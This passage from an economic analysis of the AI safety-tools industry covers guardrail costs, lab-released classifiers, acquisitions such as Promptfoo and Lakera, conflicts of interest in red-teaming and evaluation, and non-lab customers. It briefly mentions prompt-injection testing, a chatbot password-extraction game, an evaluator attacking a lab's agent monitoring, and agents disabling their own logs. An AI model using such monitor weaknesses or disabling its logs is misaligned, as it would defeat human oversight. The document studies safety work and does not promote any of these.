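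Using the chips more efficiently changes the break-even point less. Processing messages in large groups cuts the computing cost to about $0.004 per 1,000 messages, though each message then has to wait for its group. Staff costs would still keep the break-even point at around 40 million. But prices could fall a long way, since Azure's list price is about six times the cost of running Qwen3Guard on one message at a time and nearly 180 times the cost of running it on large groups.

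OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free to use and needs no servers, so the deployer would pay only for half an engineer, at $10,000 a month. That is less than either alternative would cost at any volume, but the endpoint misses more harmful messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the deployer receives 100,000 harmful messages a month. On Waibl and colleagues' figures, Qwen3Guard would catch about 20,800 more of them than the endpoint would, for an extra $55,800, or $2.68 each. That is worth paying if the messages encourage suicide, but not if they are mostly spam.

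False alarms could cost more than all of this. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but the sample is so small that its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.3%. At 100 million messages a month, that would mean 1.3 million false alarms. If customers appealed 1% of them and staff spent five minutes on each appeal, the deployer would need about 1,080 staff hours a month, or roughly seven more people.

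A model that reads a policy also costs more to run, because it has to reread the policy for each message. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a chip with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, and deployers can also rent it from a hosting company at $0.07 per million input tokens. At that price, a policy of 2,000 tokens, about three pages, would add $14,000 to the monthly bill for 100 million messages, unless the host discounted repeated text.

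### Why labs give these tools away

Suppose a retailer would pay OpenAI $100,000 a month to run a chatbot but also needs a filter that costs $76,000. It might abandon the project over the price of the filter. If OpenAI supplies the filter free, it gains a customer worth $1.2 million a year. Economists call such products complements because a lower price for one increases demand for the other. A startup that sells only the filter can't recover its costs through chatbot revenue.

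Labs that release open-weight models have another reason to offer free classifiers. Once someone has downloaded Llama or gpt-oss, Meta or OpenAI can no longer filter what the model writes, but a classifier lets the people running it filter its output themselves. Releasing one also takes little extra work for a lab that has already built something similar for its own use, as OpenAI had.

Free tools can also set standards. If many developers organise their policies around Llama Guard's categories, or describe their models in terms of Petri's results, Meta and Anthropic influence what the industry checks for. The labs have given up some of this control. OpenAI and Google helped found ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that develops shared safety tools, and ROOST worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit evaluator (Mitchell,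 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

The labs also want to reduce harm, and the strongest evidence of this is OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so a startup can hardly collect them to train a model. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new images, and that the makers of those classifiers were reluctant to publish evidence of how well they worked. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American reporting hotline.

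OpenAI estimates that the new classifier flags 48% fewer images for human review than its previous tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At one early user, fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the images flagged with high confidence were abuse images not seen before. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card covering the training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues say this gives platforms the information they need to use such a system well.

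A free safety tool from a lab can improve safety and still hurt independent firms. Suppose a vendor has 50 customers who each pay $40,000 a year, for $2 million in total. A lab then releases a free classifier, and 1,000 small websites that could not afford the vendor install it. Far more people are protected than before, but 20 of the vendor's customers also switch, and its revenue falls to $1.2 million. If the vendor needs $1.5 million to stay in business, it closes, and its remaining 30 customers lose a product that suited them better than the free one.

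The free tool may also be worse than the one it replaces. Many buyers can't tell a classifier that catches 70% of harmful prompts from one that catches 90%, so they may choose the free one from a famous lab. If most of the paid vendors disappear, nobody has to keep the free tools up to date, because a lab that loses interest in a guardrail loses no revenue by neglecting it.

Other startups benefit, because using a free classifier in their products lowers their costs. SafetyKit, which helps online platforms review content, tested both gpt-oss-safeguard and the image classifier before their release. It can pass the savings on to its customers or keep them as profit, as long as its customers are paying for more than the classifier.

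### The labs' own security products

The labs charge for other security work. On 20 February 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in a company's software and suggests fixes. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each fell by about 8% that day, according to press reports. CrowdStrike mainly detects intruders on computers, and Cloudflare mainly protects websites and networks, so neither depended on scanning code. Investors were probably worried about what Anthropic would sell next. A one-day fall in share price does not show whether either company lost customers.

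Later in the year, The Information reported that companies were moving their security budgets towards AI tools and away from older software from firms such as Cisco and SentinelOne, according to Dotan and colleagues. The Information attributed the shift to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in the spring. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, said his company had used AI models to replace some of its expensive outside security consultants. In September Altman was promoting OpenAI's models to electricity companies as a defence for the grid. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the release of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised product, on 5 November.

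Labs have good reason to charge for vulnerability searches and give filters away. A filter reads each message once and uses little computing power, while a search can run a frontier model for hours, so the customer buys a lot of the lab's main product. OpenAI and Anthropic also needed new sources of growth to satisfy investors, and some of their largest customers had begun to watch AI spending more closely.

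The boom may not last. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the vulnerabilities came from old software, so demand could fall once companies repaired it. Until then, small security consultancies are probably more exposed than CrowdStrike, because they sell the hours of expert work that the models replace.

### What customers may still pay for

Guardrail vendors often advertise that they work with every lab's models, but this gives a text filter little advantage over the labs' free tools, because Llama Guard can check a message from Claude as easily as one from Llama. Cloud companies also offer filters that work with several labs' models. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* tested filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Google alongside Lakera's. Broad coverage is more useful in a monitor for agents, such as Apollo's Watcher, because each coding agent records its actions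 differently and changes often. OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to keep up with changes to each other's agents.

OpenAI's comparison with specially trained classifiers suggests that data from customers can make a classifier more accurate. Lakera has collected many real attacks, partly through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. But in a test on prompt injection, PIGuard came within four percentage points of Lakera Guard's detection rate with far fewer false alarms, so the data did not give Lakera a clear lead in that test. Data about one customer's business is harder for outsiders to copy, but the customer usually owns it and can use it to retrain a free model.

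Companies in regulated industries need records of what a guardrail blocked, which policy applied at the time and who overruled it. gpt-oss-safeguard outputs its reasoning, which helps, but the deployer has to build the system that stores it and controls who can change it. A model's explanation of its own decision can also be wrong. In a small side experiment, Waibl and colleagues asked a model which of two innocent stories seemed more threatening. It reliably picked the one written after a request about atomic weapons, then justified the choice with phrases that weren't threatening. The experiment tested explanations given after the choice, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it decides, but an auditor would still want other evidence. Record-keeping software is not hard to write, so vendors can charge for the convenience, but probably not much.

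Developers of free software rarely accept liability when it fails. The Apache 2.0 licence offers gpt-oss-safeguard without any warranty, so a bank whose filter fails has no claim against OpenAI. Paid tools don't always offer more protection. Microsoft guarantees that Azure AI Content Safety will be available, but the usual remedy for an outage is a credit against the bill, which would not cover a lawsuit over a message that the filter missed. A startup that promised to pay for such losses would be selling something the labs don't give away, but it would need enough capital to pay, and a single month of heavy claims could bankrupt it.

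Startups that sell specialist tests are better protected from free tools than those that sell general ones. In *Why eval startups fail*, Liao (2025) argued that independent evaluation startups had few potential customers, because developers who can understand an evaluation can usually run it themselves. He also thought skilled staff would leave for better-paid work on training models. He made an exception for safety evaluations, but Petri and Bloom have since made some of those cheap too. Anthropic says that evaluations take a long time to develop and soon become obsolete, and Bloom can generate a new set from a description of the behaviour. A startup that sells a standard test for flattery is therefore in trouble. Irregular is in a stronger position because its work requires a realistic company network for a model to attack and security experts to interpret what happened, and Bloom can't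 supply either.

Independence is hard for a lab to copy, but it matters more for evaluations than for filters. Petri is free and OpenAI could run it on its own models, yet it still brought in Apollo and METR. A shop filtering abuse out of its chatbot has less reason to care who made the filter, as long as it works. Firms that no lab owns can still have conflicts of interest. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, a public ranking of 24 systems, comes from a company that sells guardrails and whose own products lead most of the categories.

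## Promptfoo and Lakera: being bought by a lab or by a security company

In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a startup whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, including those built on competitors' models. Six months earlier Check Point, an Israeli security company that does not train frontier models, had agreed to buy Lakera, the guardrail vendor. Both startups sold mainly to deployers, but only Promptfoo's customers now have to consider whether the owner of their testing software wants some models to look better than others.

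### What Promptfoo did and who used it

Ian Webster led the team working on language models at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users, before founding Promptfoo with Michael D'Angelo in 2024. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he noticed that the tools his team used to keep its products safe came from an earlier era of software.

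A developer who uses Promptfoo writes a file that lists prompts, the answers they should produce and the rules for grading. The software sends the prompts to one or more models or applications and scores the replies using fixed rules or another model, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) explains. A bank could use it to test whether its chatbot reveals a customer's balance to someone who claims to be an auditor. The bank could repeat the test automatically whenever it changed the chatbot's code or switched models, and see which answers had become worse.

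Promptfoo's basic tool is free and open source, and the company also sold a version for large businesses. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 (over 125 companies) relied on it. The Next Web gave much lower figures of 125,000 developers and 30-plus Fortune 500 companies. These may be older, or may leave out companies where a few engineers had downloaded the free tool but no one was paying Promptfoo.

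Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors including Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. Kovacs's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives the startup's last reported valuation as $86 million, after a funding round in July 2025. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

### Promptfoo after the announcement

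OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents. Frontier would test the agents for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools, and keep records of the tests for auditors and regulators. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) links the purchase to the pressure on labs to prove that companies can trust agents with sensitive data. OpenAI promised to continue Promptfoo's open-source project, and its founders promised to keep serving Promptfoo's existing customers.

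The deal apparently closed within a week of being announced. OpenAI said in the announcement that the purchase still had to meet the usual closing conditions, but Promptfoo said in a documentation notice dated 16 March that it had joined OpenAI.

The code is still available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. The project's history contained 8,187 commits, or saved changes, in April and 8,699 in a copy of the repository from August, so developers probably made at least 500 changes in about four months. This shows only that work continued, because a commit can be anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a new type of attack.

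Promptfoo has also kept supporting rival models, and after the sale it still advertised side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Anthropic could not easily cut Promptfoo off as it cut off Windsurf, because users connect Promptfoo to Claude with their own Anthropic accounts, and Anthropic would have to refuse service to those customers.

There is less evidence about what users did. Sacra's analyst forecast, *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, says that companies using several labs' models may move to neutral competitors such as Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security. The founders' user figures date from the day of the announcement, so they cannot show whether anyone left afterwards. Two of those three competitors have also sold themselves, but to larger security companies that don't compete with OpenAI's models.

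Users who distrust OpenAI can fork the code, meaning copy it and develop it separately, which would protect them from a sudden change in the licence. But a red-teaming tool needs constant work as attackers find new methods, and TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo* points out that the project's 248 contributors and large corporate users would not automatically move to a fork.

### A tester that belongs to one of the companies it tests

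The model that grades the answers is an obvious place for bias to enter. TinyFish, a critical commentary on the deal, reports that Promptfoo's default grader for red teaming already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time. Take a bank that is choosing between GPT and Claude for its chatbot. It runs 1,000 attacks on each, and each model gives 40 harmful answers. If the grader overlooks a quarter of GPT's failures but only a tenth of Claude's, the bank's results will be:

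GPT: 40 × 0.75 = 30 failures

Claude: 40 × 0.90 = 36 failures

The bank may then choose GPT because of a difference that does not exist. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI planning it, because a model may rate answers in its own style as more acceptable. The bank could guard against it by having people or a second model regrade a sample, but many users keep the default settings.

Promptfoo's developers also decide which attacks the tool includes. If, as OpenAI employees, they learned of a new way to jailbreak an unreleased GPT model, they could hardly publish it before OpenAI had fixed the weakness. They would have less reason to wait if they found a similar weakness in Claude. Over time, the public tool could become better at finding Claude's faults than GPT's, even if every attack in it were genuine.

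Customers may also worry about their data. Promptfoo runs on the user's own computer, but testing an online model means sending prompts to the company that runs it. The documentation's claim that prompts never leave the machine can therefore be true only of Promptfoo's own part in the process. If a bank uses a GPT model on OpenAI's servers to grade answers from Claude, OpenAI also receives those answers. Contracts can restrict what OpenAI does with them, but a bank that chose Claude partly to keep its data away from OpenAI would need to change the grader.

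The conflict is greatest on Frontier, where a company could build an agent from OpenAI's models, run it on OpenAI's platform, test it with OpenAI's tool and give a regulator a report that the same platform produced. Because this is convenient, many companies that would never have bought a separate testing product may now test their agents. But when the test concerns a weakness in the model itself, OpenAI is reporting on its own product. A cautious regulator or insurer would want someone else to repeat at least some of the tests.

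Ownership matters less for much of Promptfoo's everyday work. If a retailer wants to know whether its chatbot gives out discount codes, OpenAI has no reason to hide the answer, and a serious leak on Frontier would embarrass OpenAI as well as the retailer. Users can also read the open-source code to check how it chooses attacks and calculates scores.

OpenAI could reduce the remaining doubts by giving Promptfoo's open-source project to an outside body, as Anthropic did when it handed Petri to Meridian Labs. It could still sell the version inside Frontier. TinyFish notes that OpenAI announced no formal separation between the open-source project and the Frontier version when it bought Promptfoo.

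### Stainless and Trail of Bits

Two months later, Anthropic bought Stainless, a company that also supplied its rivals. Alex Rattray founded Stainless in 2022. Its software turns the technical description of an API into an SDK, a library that lets programmers use the API in languages such as Python or Java. Stainless is not a safety startup, but it had the same labs as customers. According to Anthropic (2026), it had generated every official Anthropic SDK since the early days of Claude's API. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic acquires SDK tooling startup Stainless for over 300M* reports that it did similar work for OpenAI and Google.

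Anthropic announced its purchase of Stainless on 18 May 2026 without giving a price. The Information had reported talks at more than $300 million. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it would wind down all of Stainless's hosted products, including the SDK generator, according to *Anthropic Acquires SDK Startup Stainless Used by OpenAI and Google*. Anthropic's own announcement did not mention the closure.

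*Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Anthropic's purchase of Stainless as part of a contest between labs over how easily developers can build with their models. Anthropic may have wanted to deprive OpenAI and Google of a good supplier, or just to have Stainless's engineers work only on Claude. Either way, the other customers lose the service. OpenAI and Google have plenty of programmers who can maintain SDKs, so the loss is probably a nuisance for them. It is a bigger problem for a small company that relied on Stainless to update its libraries in five languages.

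Anthropic could switch off Stainless's generator because it ran on Stainless's own servers. OpenAI could not have closed Promptfoo so completely, because Promptfoo's users have copies of the code and a licence to keep using them. A deployer worried that its testing supplier might be sold should therefore check whether it could keep running the software without the supplier's help.

A consultancy is different again, because its customers depend on its staff. Trail of Bits, which OpenAI has discussed buying, was founded in 2012 and has more than 100 employees, most of them security engineers, according to *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Its founders believed that security companies kept too much knowledge secret, which let the same flaws reappear everywhere. The firm has published more than 100 open-source projects, and its automated bug-finding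 system won second place and $3 million in an AI competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

The two companies were partners before the talks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme they launched on 22 June to repair important open-source software. OpenAI's models search for flaws, and security engineers check the findings so that false reports don't overwhelm the volunteers who maintain the software. By October OpenAI was in early talks to buy the firm. By early December neither company had announced a deal or an end to the talks.

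Trail of Bits also audits products from OpenAI's competitors. It has examined Meta's WhatsApp feature for processing private messages with AI and Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, and published lessons from both audits. If OpenAI bought the firm, Meta might take its work elsewhere, as Google did when Meta bought a stake in Scale AI. The public would then lose some audits even if OpenAI never asked Trail of Bits to change its reports.

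### Lakera inside Check Point

David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021, with headquarters in Zurich and San Francisco. It sold Lakera Guard, a guardrail, and Lakera Red, which tests applications before launch. Check Point (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that it would buy Lakera and make it the foundation of a global research centre for AI security. According to Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*, Check Point had first looked at more than 20 AI security startups, and Lakera had about 70 employees.

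Check Point did not at first disclose what it paid for Lakera, and the press estimated the price at $300 million. In its annual results, Check Point (2026) reported that it had completed the purchase in the last quarter of 2025 for about $190 million in net cash. That is about $2.7 million per Lakera employee. The two prices may not cover exactly the same things, because net cash leaves out the money Lakera already had in the bank and might also exclude shares or bonuses for employees who stayed.

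The Lakera name has gradually disappeared from the products. CRN's *Check Point To Buy AI Cybersecurity Startup Lakera* called them Lakera Red and Lakera Guard when the companies announced the sale. The press release from that day on Check Point's website now calls them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security.

In March 2026, six months after buying Lakera, Check Point combined Lakera's technology with its own and that of Cyata, another startup it had just bought, in a product called AI Defense Plane. One part controls how employees use AI tools, and another, the guardrail, protects AI applications and agents. Both were available immediately. A third part does red teaming, but Check Point (2026) offered it only in "limited release", possibly because it was still rebuilding it to work with agents.

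Customers cannot easily tell whether the guardrail has become better or worse since the sale. Check Point says Lakera Guard detects more than 98% of attacks, raises false alarms less than 0.5% of the time and answers in under 50 milliseconds. It fell short of all three figures in the independent test by Waibl and colleagues, though different prompts and settings could explain much of the gap. To measure the effect of the sale, a customer would have to keep a set of its own messages from before the sale and run them again.

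### Other sales of AI security startups

Lakera sold itself during a rush of acquisitions, and four of the sales in the table took place in September 2025. Kovacs reports that SecurityWeek, a trade publication, counted 13 purchases involving AI companies among the 426 security deals it tracked in 2025, up from eight in 2024. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* describes established security companies hurrying to add protection for AI to their existing products.

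| Startup | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Press estimates of $650 million to $700 million |
| Apex | Tenable | May 2025 | About $100 million |
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | June 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | Press estimate of $250 million |
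| Aim | Cato Networks | September 2025 | Press estimates of $300 million or more |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | Press estimate of $260 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $190 million, net of cash |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Cyata | Check Point | February 2026 | Probably under $65 million |
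| Koi | Palo Alto Networks | February 2026 | Reportedly $400 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Stainless (developer tools) | Anthropic | May 2026 | Reportedly more than $300 million |

F5 and Check Point published the prices they paid for CalypsoAI and Lakera. Most of the other figures are press estimates and could be as far off as the press estimate for Lakera. The figure for Cyata is a deduction from a report, cited by SecurityWeek, that Check Point paid about $150 million in total for Cyata, Cyclops and Rotate. Cyclops cost $85 million, which leaves about $65 million for Cyata and Rotate together.

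Most of these startups sold guardrails, application testing or controls on employees' use of AI. Security companies have shown less interest in firms that mainly evaluate unreleased models, such as Apollo or Irregular, probably because few of their own customers need such tests.

More startups may be sold. In an interview reported in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole expected some kinds of AI security product to become features of larger ones. Free guardrails from the labs and others also make this more likely, since a large security company can include a filter in a subscription and earn its money on the rest.

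### Labs and security companies as buyers

Security companies and labs value a startup differently. Check Point says it protects more than 100,000 organisations. If 1% of them paid $40,000 a year for Lakera's technology, an invented but plausible price, Check Point would take in $40 million a year, enough to match the purchase price in less than five years, before costs. OpenAI can afford to earn nothing directly from Promptfoo if better testing persuades companies to run more agents on Frontier. A lab may also want a startup's skills for its own research, which can justify a far higher price, such as the $5 billion or more that OpenAI discussed with Goodfire.

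These sales don't show whether a lab or a security company would pay more for the same startup. Lakera's price was 2.2 times Promptfoo's last valuation, but buyers usually pay more than the last valuation, so OpenAI may have paid a similar amount for Promptfoo. Bargaining power probably matters as much as the type of buyer. Check Point had over 20 startups to choose from, so a guardrail vendor that asked too much could expect Check Point to buy a competitor.

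Neither kind of sale guarantees that a product will survive. Security companies usually want to keep selling what they bought, but they may rename it, merge it with other products and stop offering it separately. A customer that wanted only Lakera's filter may have to negotiate for a whole package. Labs have been less consistent. Anthropic closed Stainless's hosted service, while OpenAI has continued Promptfoo's open-source project.

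Check Point has a clear advantage in neutrality between model makers. It gains nothing if a customer picks Claude over GPT, so it has no obvious reason to favour either in a test. But it has a different conflict of interest, because its AI Defense Plane includes both red teaming and the guardrails meant to stop the attacks. Finding many weaknesses in an unprotected chatbot helps Check Point sell the guardrails, while finding weaknesses in the guardrails hurts sales. Its tests of its own guardrails therefore deserve more scepticism than its comparisons of two labs' models.

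The public may lose more research when a startup sells to a lab than when it sells to a security company, though there is little evidence so far. Promptfoo's code has remained open, and Check Point has continued Gandalf, Lakera's public hacking game, with a new version about attacks on agents. Trail of Bits would be a harder test of whether research stays public under OpenAI's ownership. It was founded partly to publish its methods, and some of its most useful work describes weaknesses in products from OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI would also have good security reasons to keep some findings secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was withholding research out of ordinary caution or commercial interest.

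So far the founders have mostly stayed. Haber became Check Point's vice president for AI security and presented AI Defense Plane to the press. In August 2026 Promptfoo still listed Webster as chief executive and D'Angelo as chief technology officer. This doesn't show much yet, because founders often receive part of their payment only if they stay for several years. What their engineers work on matters more for the field. At Check Point they protect customers' applications, whichever lab's model those use. At OpenAI some of them may move on to testing OpenAI's own models before release. That could prevent more harm than their old work did, but nobody outside OpenAI could hire them to do testing.

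### Does the hope of a sale change a startup's behaviour?

How much a startup stands to lose by embarrassing a lab that might buy it depends partly on who else is interested. Suppose a lab would pay $300 million for a startup and a security company would pay $200 million. If a harsh report about the lab cut the chance of its making an offer from 20% to 10%, the shareholders' expected loss would be:

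0.10 × ($300 million − $200 million) = $10 million

If no security company were interested and the startup were worth only $100 million on its own, the expected loss would double to $20 million. For a founder with a fifth of the shares, the expected loss would rise from $2 million to $4 million. Because many security companies are looking to buy guardrail vendors, those vendors should find it easier to criticise labs. An evaluator of unreleased models has fewer alternative buyers and so more to lose by offending a lab.

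A harsh report could also raise the price of the red-teaming company that wrote it. A lab that wants to find its own faults would rather buy a team that has found some, and a company whose reports never embarrass anyone seems less skilled. Much depends on whether the people deciding on the purchase care more about the team's skill or the bad publicity.

In all three cases involving labs, the startup already had a relationship with its buyer or possible buyer. Anthropic was one of Stainless's first customers, Promptfoo listed OpenAI as a user, and OpenAI ran a joint programme with Trail of Bits about four months before news of the talks. One would expect this pattern if startups courted their future owners, but also if labs preferred to buy companies whose work they knew, which would require no favouritism.

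There is no public evidence that Promptfoo, Stainless or Trail of Bits softened a finding in the hope of a sale. The closest evidence comes from bond ratings, where S&P raised its grades most for the issuers likely to bring it higher fees. This suggests that the prospect of money can influence a judgement, but the comparison is limited because a rating agency expects repeat business from the same issuer, while a startup can sell itself only once.

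Researchers have an unusual chance to check Promptfoo for a bias towards GPT, because the older versions of its code are still public. A researcher could run one version from early 2025, one from just before the sale and one from late 2026 on the same GPT and Claude models, with the same grader. If GPT's results improved relative to Claude's with each version, the researcher could examine which attacks the developers had added or removed. The comparison would not prove intent, because new attacks might favour GPT for innocent reasons, but it would show whether users should correct for a bias.

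Startups could also adopt a rule for sale talks. Apollo already keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab away from that lab's evaluation. A startup in talks with a lab could apply the same restriction to its founders and largest shareholders, and stop publishing comparisons between that lab and its rivals until the talks ended. Sale talks are almost always confidential, so the startup could not give its reason at the time, but it could tell customers in advance that the rule existed and disclose afterwards when it had applied. Readers of an old comparison would then know whether the startup had published it while negotiating with one of the labs it compared.

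## Selling to deployers, governments and insurers, and the Illinois audit law

Safety startups can reduce their dependence on the labs by selling to governments, insurers and companies that deploy AI, all of which pay for some testing. These buyers rarely want exactly what a lab wants, so a startup that switches to them usually has to change its product too. Demand will also come from an Illinois law that requires the largest labs to buy an independent audit every year from 2028.

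### The case for and against serving the labs

The best reason to work for the labs is that new dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, usually appear in their models first. This reason applies less to harms that depend on how a company uses a model. For example, a hospital can endanger patients with a badly designed chatbot built on last year's model.

Labs can also show evaluators things that other customers, such as banks, do not have. Charnock and colleagues describe a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But even evaluators inside a lab may see too little. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to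 AI agents that were often unreliable.

Fixing a weakness in the model itself also protects everyone who uses it. If 10,000 companies build on the model, a startup that helps the lab fix the weakness protects all of them, while one that sells a filter to 100 of them protects 1%. This works only if the lab acts on what the startup finds, and it does not correct mistakes that deployers make themselves.

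Against this, the labs are few, do most of their testing themselves and can withhold work from a critic. Apollo and METR have published enough criticism to show that an evaluator can resist the pressure, but no amount of courage creates more labs. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Take a startup that earns $3 million a year from each of three labs. To keep each lab at 15%, it needs total revenue of:

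$3 million ÷ 0.15 = $20 million

The labs provide $9 million of this, so other customers have to provide $11 million. At the 10% limit, other customers would have to provide $21 million. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few labs, and that work for other kinds of client would make any threshold easier to meet. An evaluator of unreleased models therefore has to work with the labs, but it has good reason to want a second line of business.

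### Deployers: Humane Intelligence

Humane Intelligence helps companies evaluate AI products for their own uses. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, its founder, Rumman Chowdhury, gives the examples of an AI agent that decides whether a customer has valid grounds to contest an insurance decision and a car navigation assistant whose maker might worry that it would distract drivers. No standard test covers either product, so the startup has to help invent one. Chowdhury says she works with every client to define a good result.

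A lab can't easily replace such work with a free tool, but the work is also hard to expand. A team that needs six weeks for each client can complete about eight projects a year, whereas a software company can sell the same program to thousands of customers.

Chowdhury's examples mostly involve everyday risks. A rejected insurance claim can ruin a family and a distracted driver can kill someone, but these harms are far smaller than the disasters that worry many evaluators of frontier models. An insurance company has little reason to pay for a test of whether its claims agent could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would have no connection to the company.

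Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should pay more attention to everyday harms. They argue that a focus on catastrophes lets developers set the agenda, while the many organisations that use AI lack evidence about its effects on their staff and customers. Kalkar and Chowdhury, two of the paper's four authors, work at Humane Intelligence, which would benefit from this shift. Their argument is still reasonable, because these harms are already happening. But if every evaluator worked only on what deployers pay for, hardly anyone outside the labs and governments would study the worst risks.

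Software that oversees AI agents may serve both purposes. Geordie AI raised $30 million to provide "air traffic control" for companies' agents (Kahn, 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*). A monitor that stops an agent from deleting customer records can use some of the same methods as one that stops an agent from disabling its own logs. But the vendor will naturally work most on the failures that customers complain about, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

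Deployers do not always want honest results either. A retailer deciding whether to buy a chatbot wants to know its faults, because they will harm the retailer. Once the retailer has launched the chatbot and needs a certificate to show customers, it has a reason to want a favorable result, like a company that pays for its own bond rating. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always appear less than impartial, and that outside accreditors should therefore supervise the firms that do the checking.

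Buyers also cannot tell which evaluators are able to do the work, according to Shea Brown, head of the assurance firm BABL AI. Fathom says that when a Fortune 100 company needs an evaluation, it calls one of a handful of recognised names. Testing a famous model probably helps a startup become one of those names, so work for the labs may help it win other customers.

Deployers also can't always supply the information an evaluator needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency did not give credible and complete answers on time, which hampered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require AI developers to share such information with evaluators of deployed systems. Without such a law, a startup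 that stops selling to labs may still need their cooperation to evaluate deployed systems.

### Governments: Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the most obvious government customer. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. They say its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially fewer resources. The British institute spends roughly as much each year as Irregular raised in 2025.

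However, the institute spends much of that money on its own testing, so it is a competitor to startups as well as a customer. Once the institute has tested a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the lab that built the model has less reason to buy a similar test from a startup. If we assume the institute spends a tenth of its budget on outside evaluators, they would receive £6.6 million. At £200,000 a person, that would pay for 33 people, fewer than Irregular employs.

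The institute already supports some outside work, including METR's and a comparison of guardrails by Waibl and colleagues. But an evaluator testing the labs' models could not expect a contract anywhere near the size of the Pentagon's $500 million contract with Scale AI.

A government does not lose sales when an evaluator criticises a lab, but its priorities can change with its ministers. In 2024 several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and by the end of 2025 they had renamed it the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The work may not have changed, but a startup that built its business around "safety" would have reason to worry about the next budget. Brundage and colleagues add that the institutes often specialise in risks that match national priorities, so a team that studies cyberattacks may find work more easily than one that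 studies deception.

Governments may also keep the results to themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely report publicly on their assessments, though the British institute publishes more than most. A startup that turns to governments to avoid a lab's redactions could find that its new client publishes even less. A government that is trying to attract AI companies might also dislike a harsh report.

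Kalkar and colleagues, who propose an official body to approve evaluators, suggest that it may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and the salary caps of government agencies. Brundage and colleagues instead propose using the state's purchasing power. A health service or defence ministry could refuse to buy frontier AI that lacked an independent audit. That would create demand for audits without a large testing budget, but the labs would presumably hire the auditors, so the original conflict of interest would return.

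### Insurers: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines testing with insurance. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

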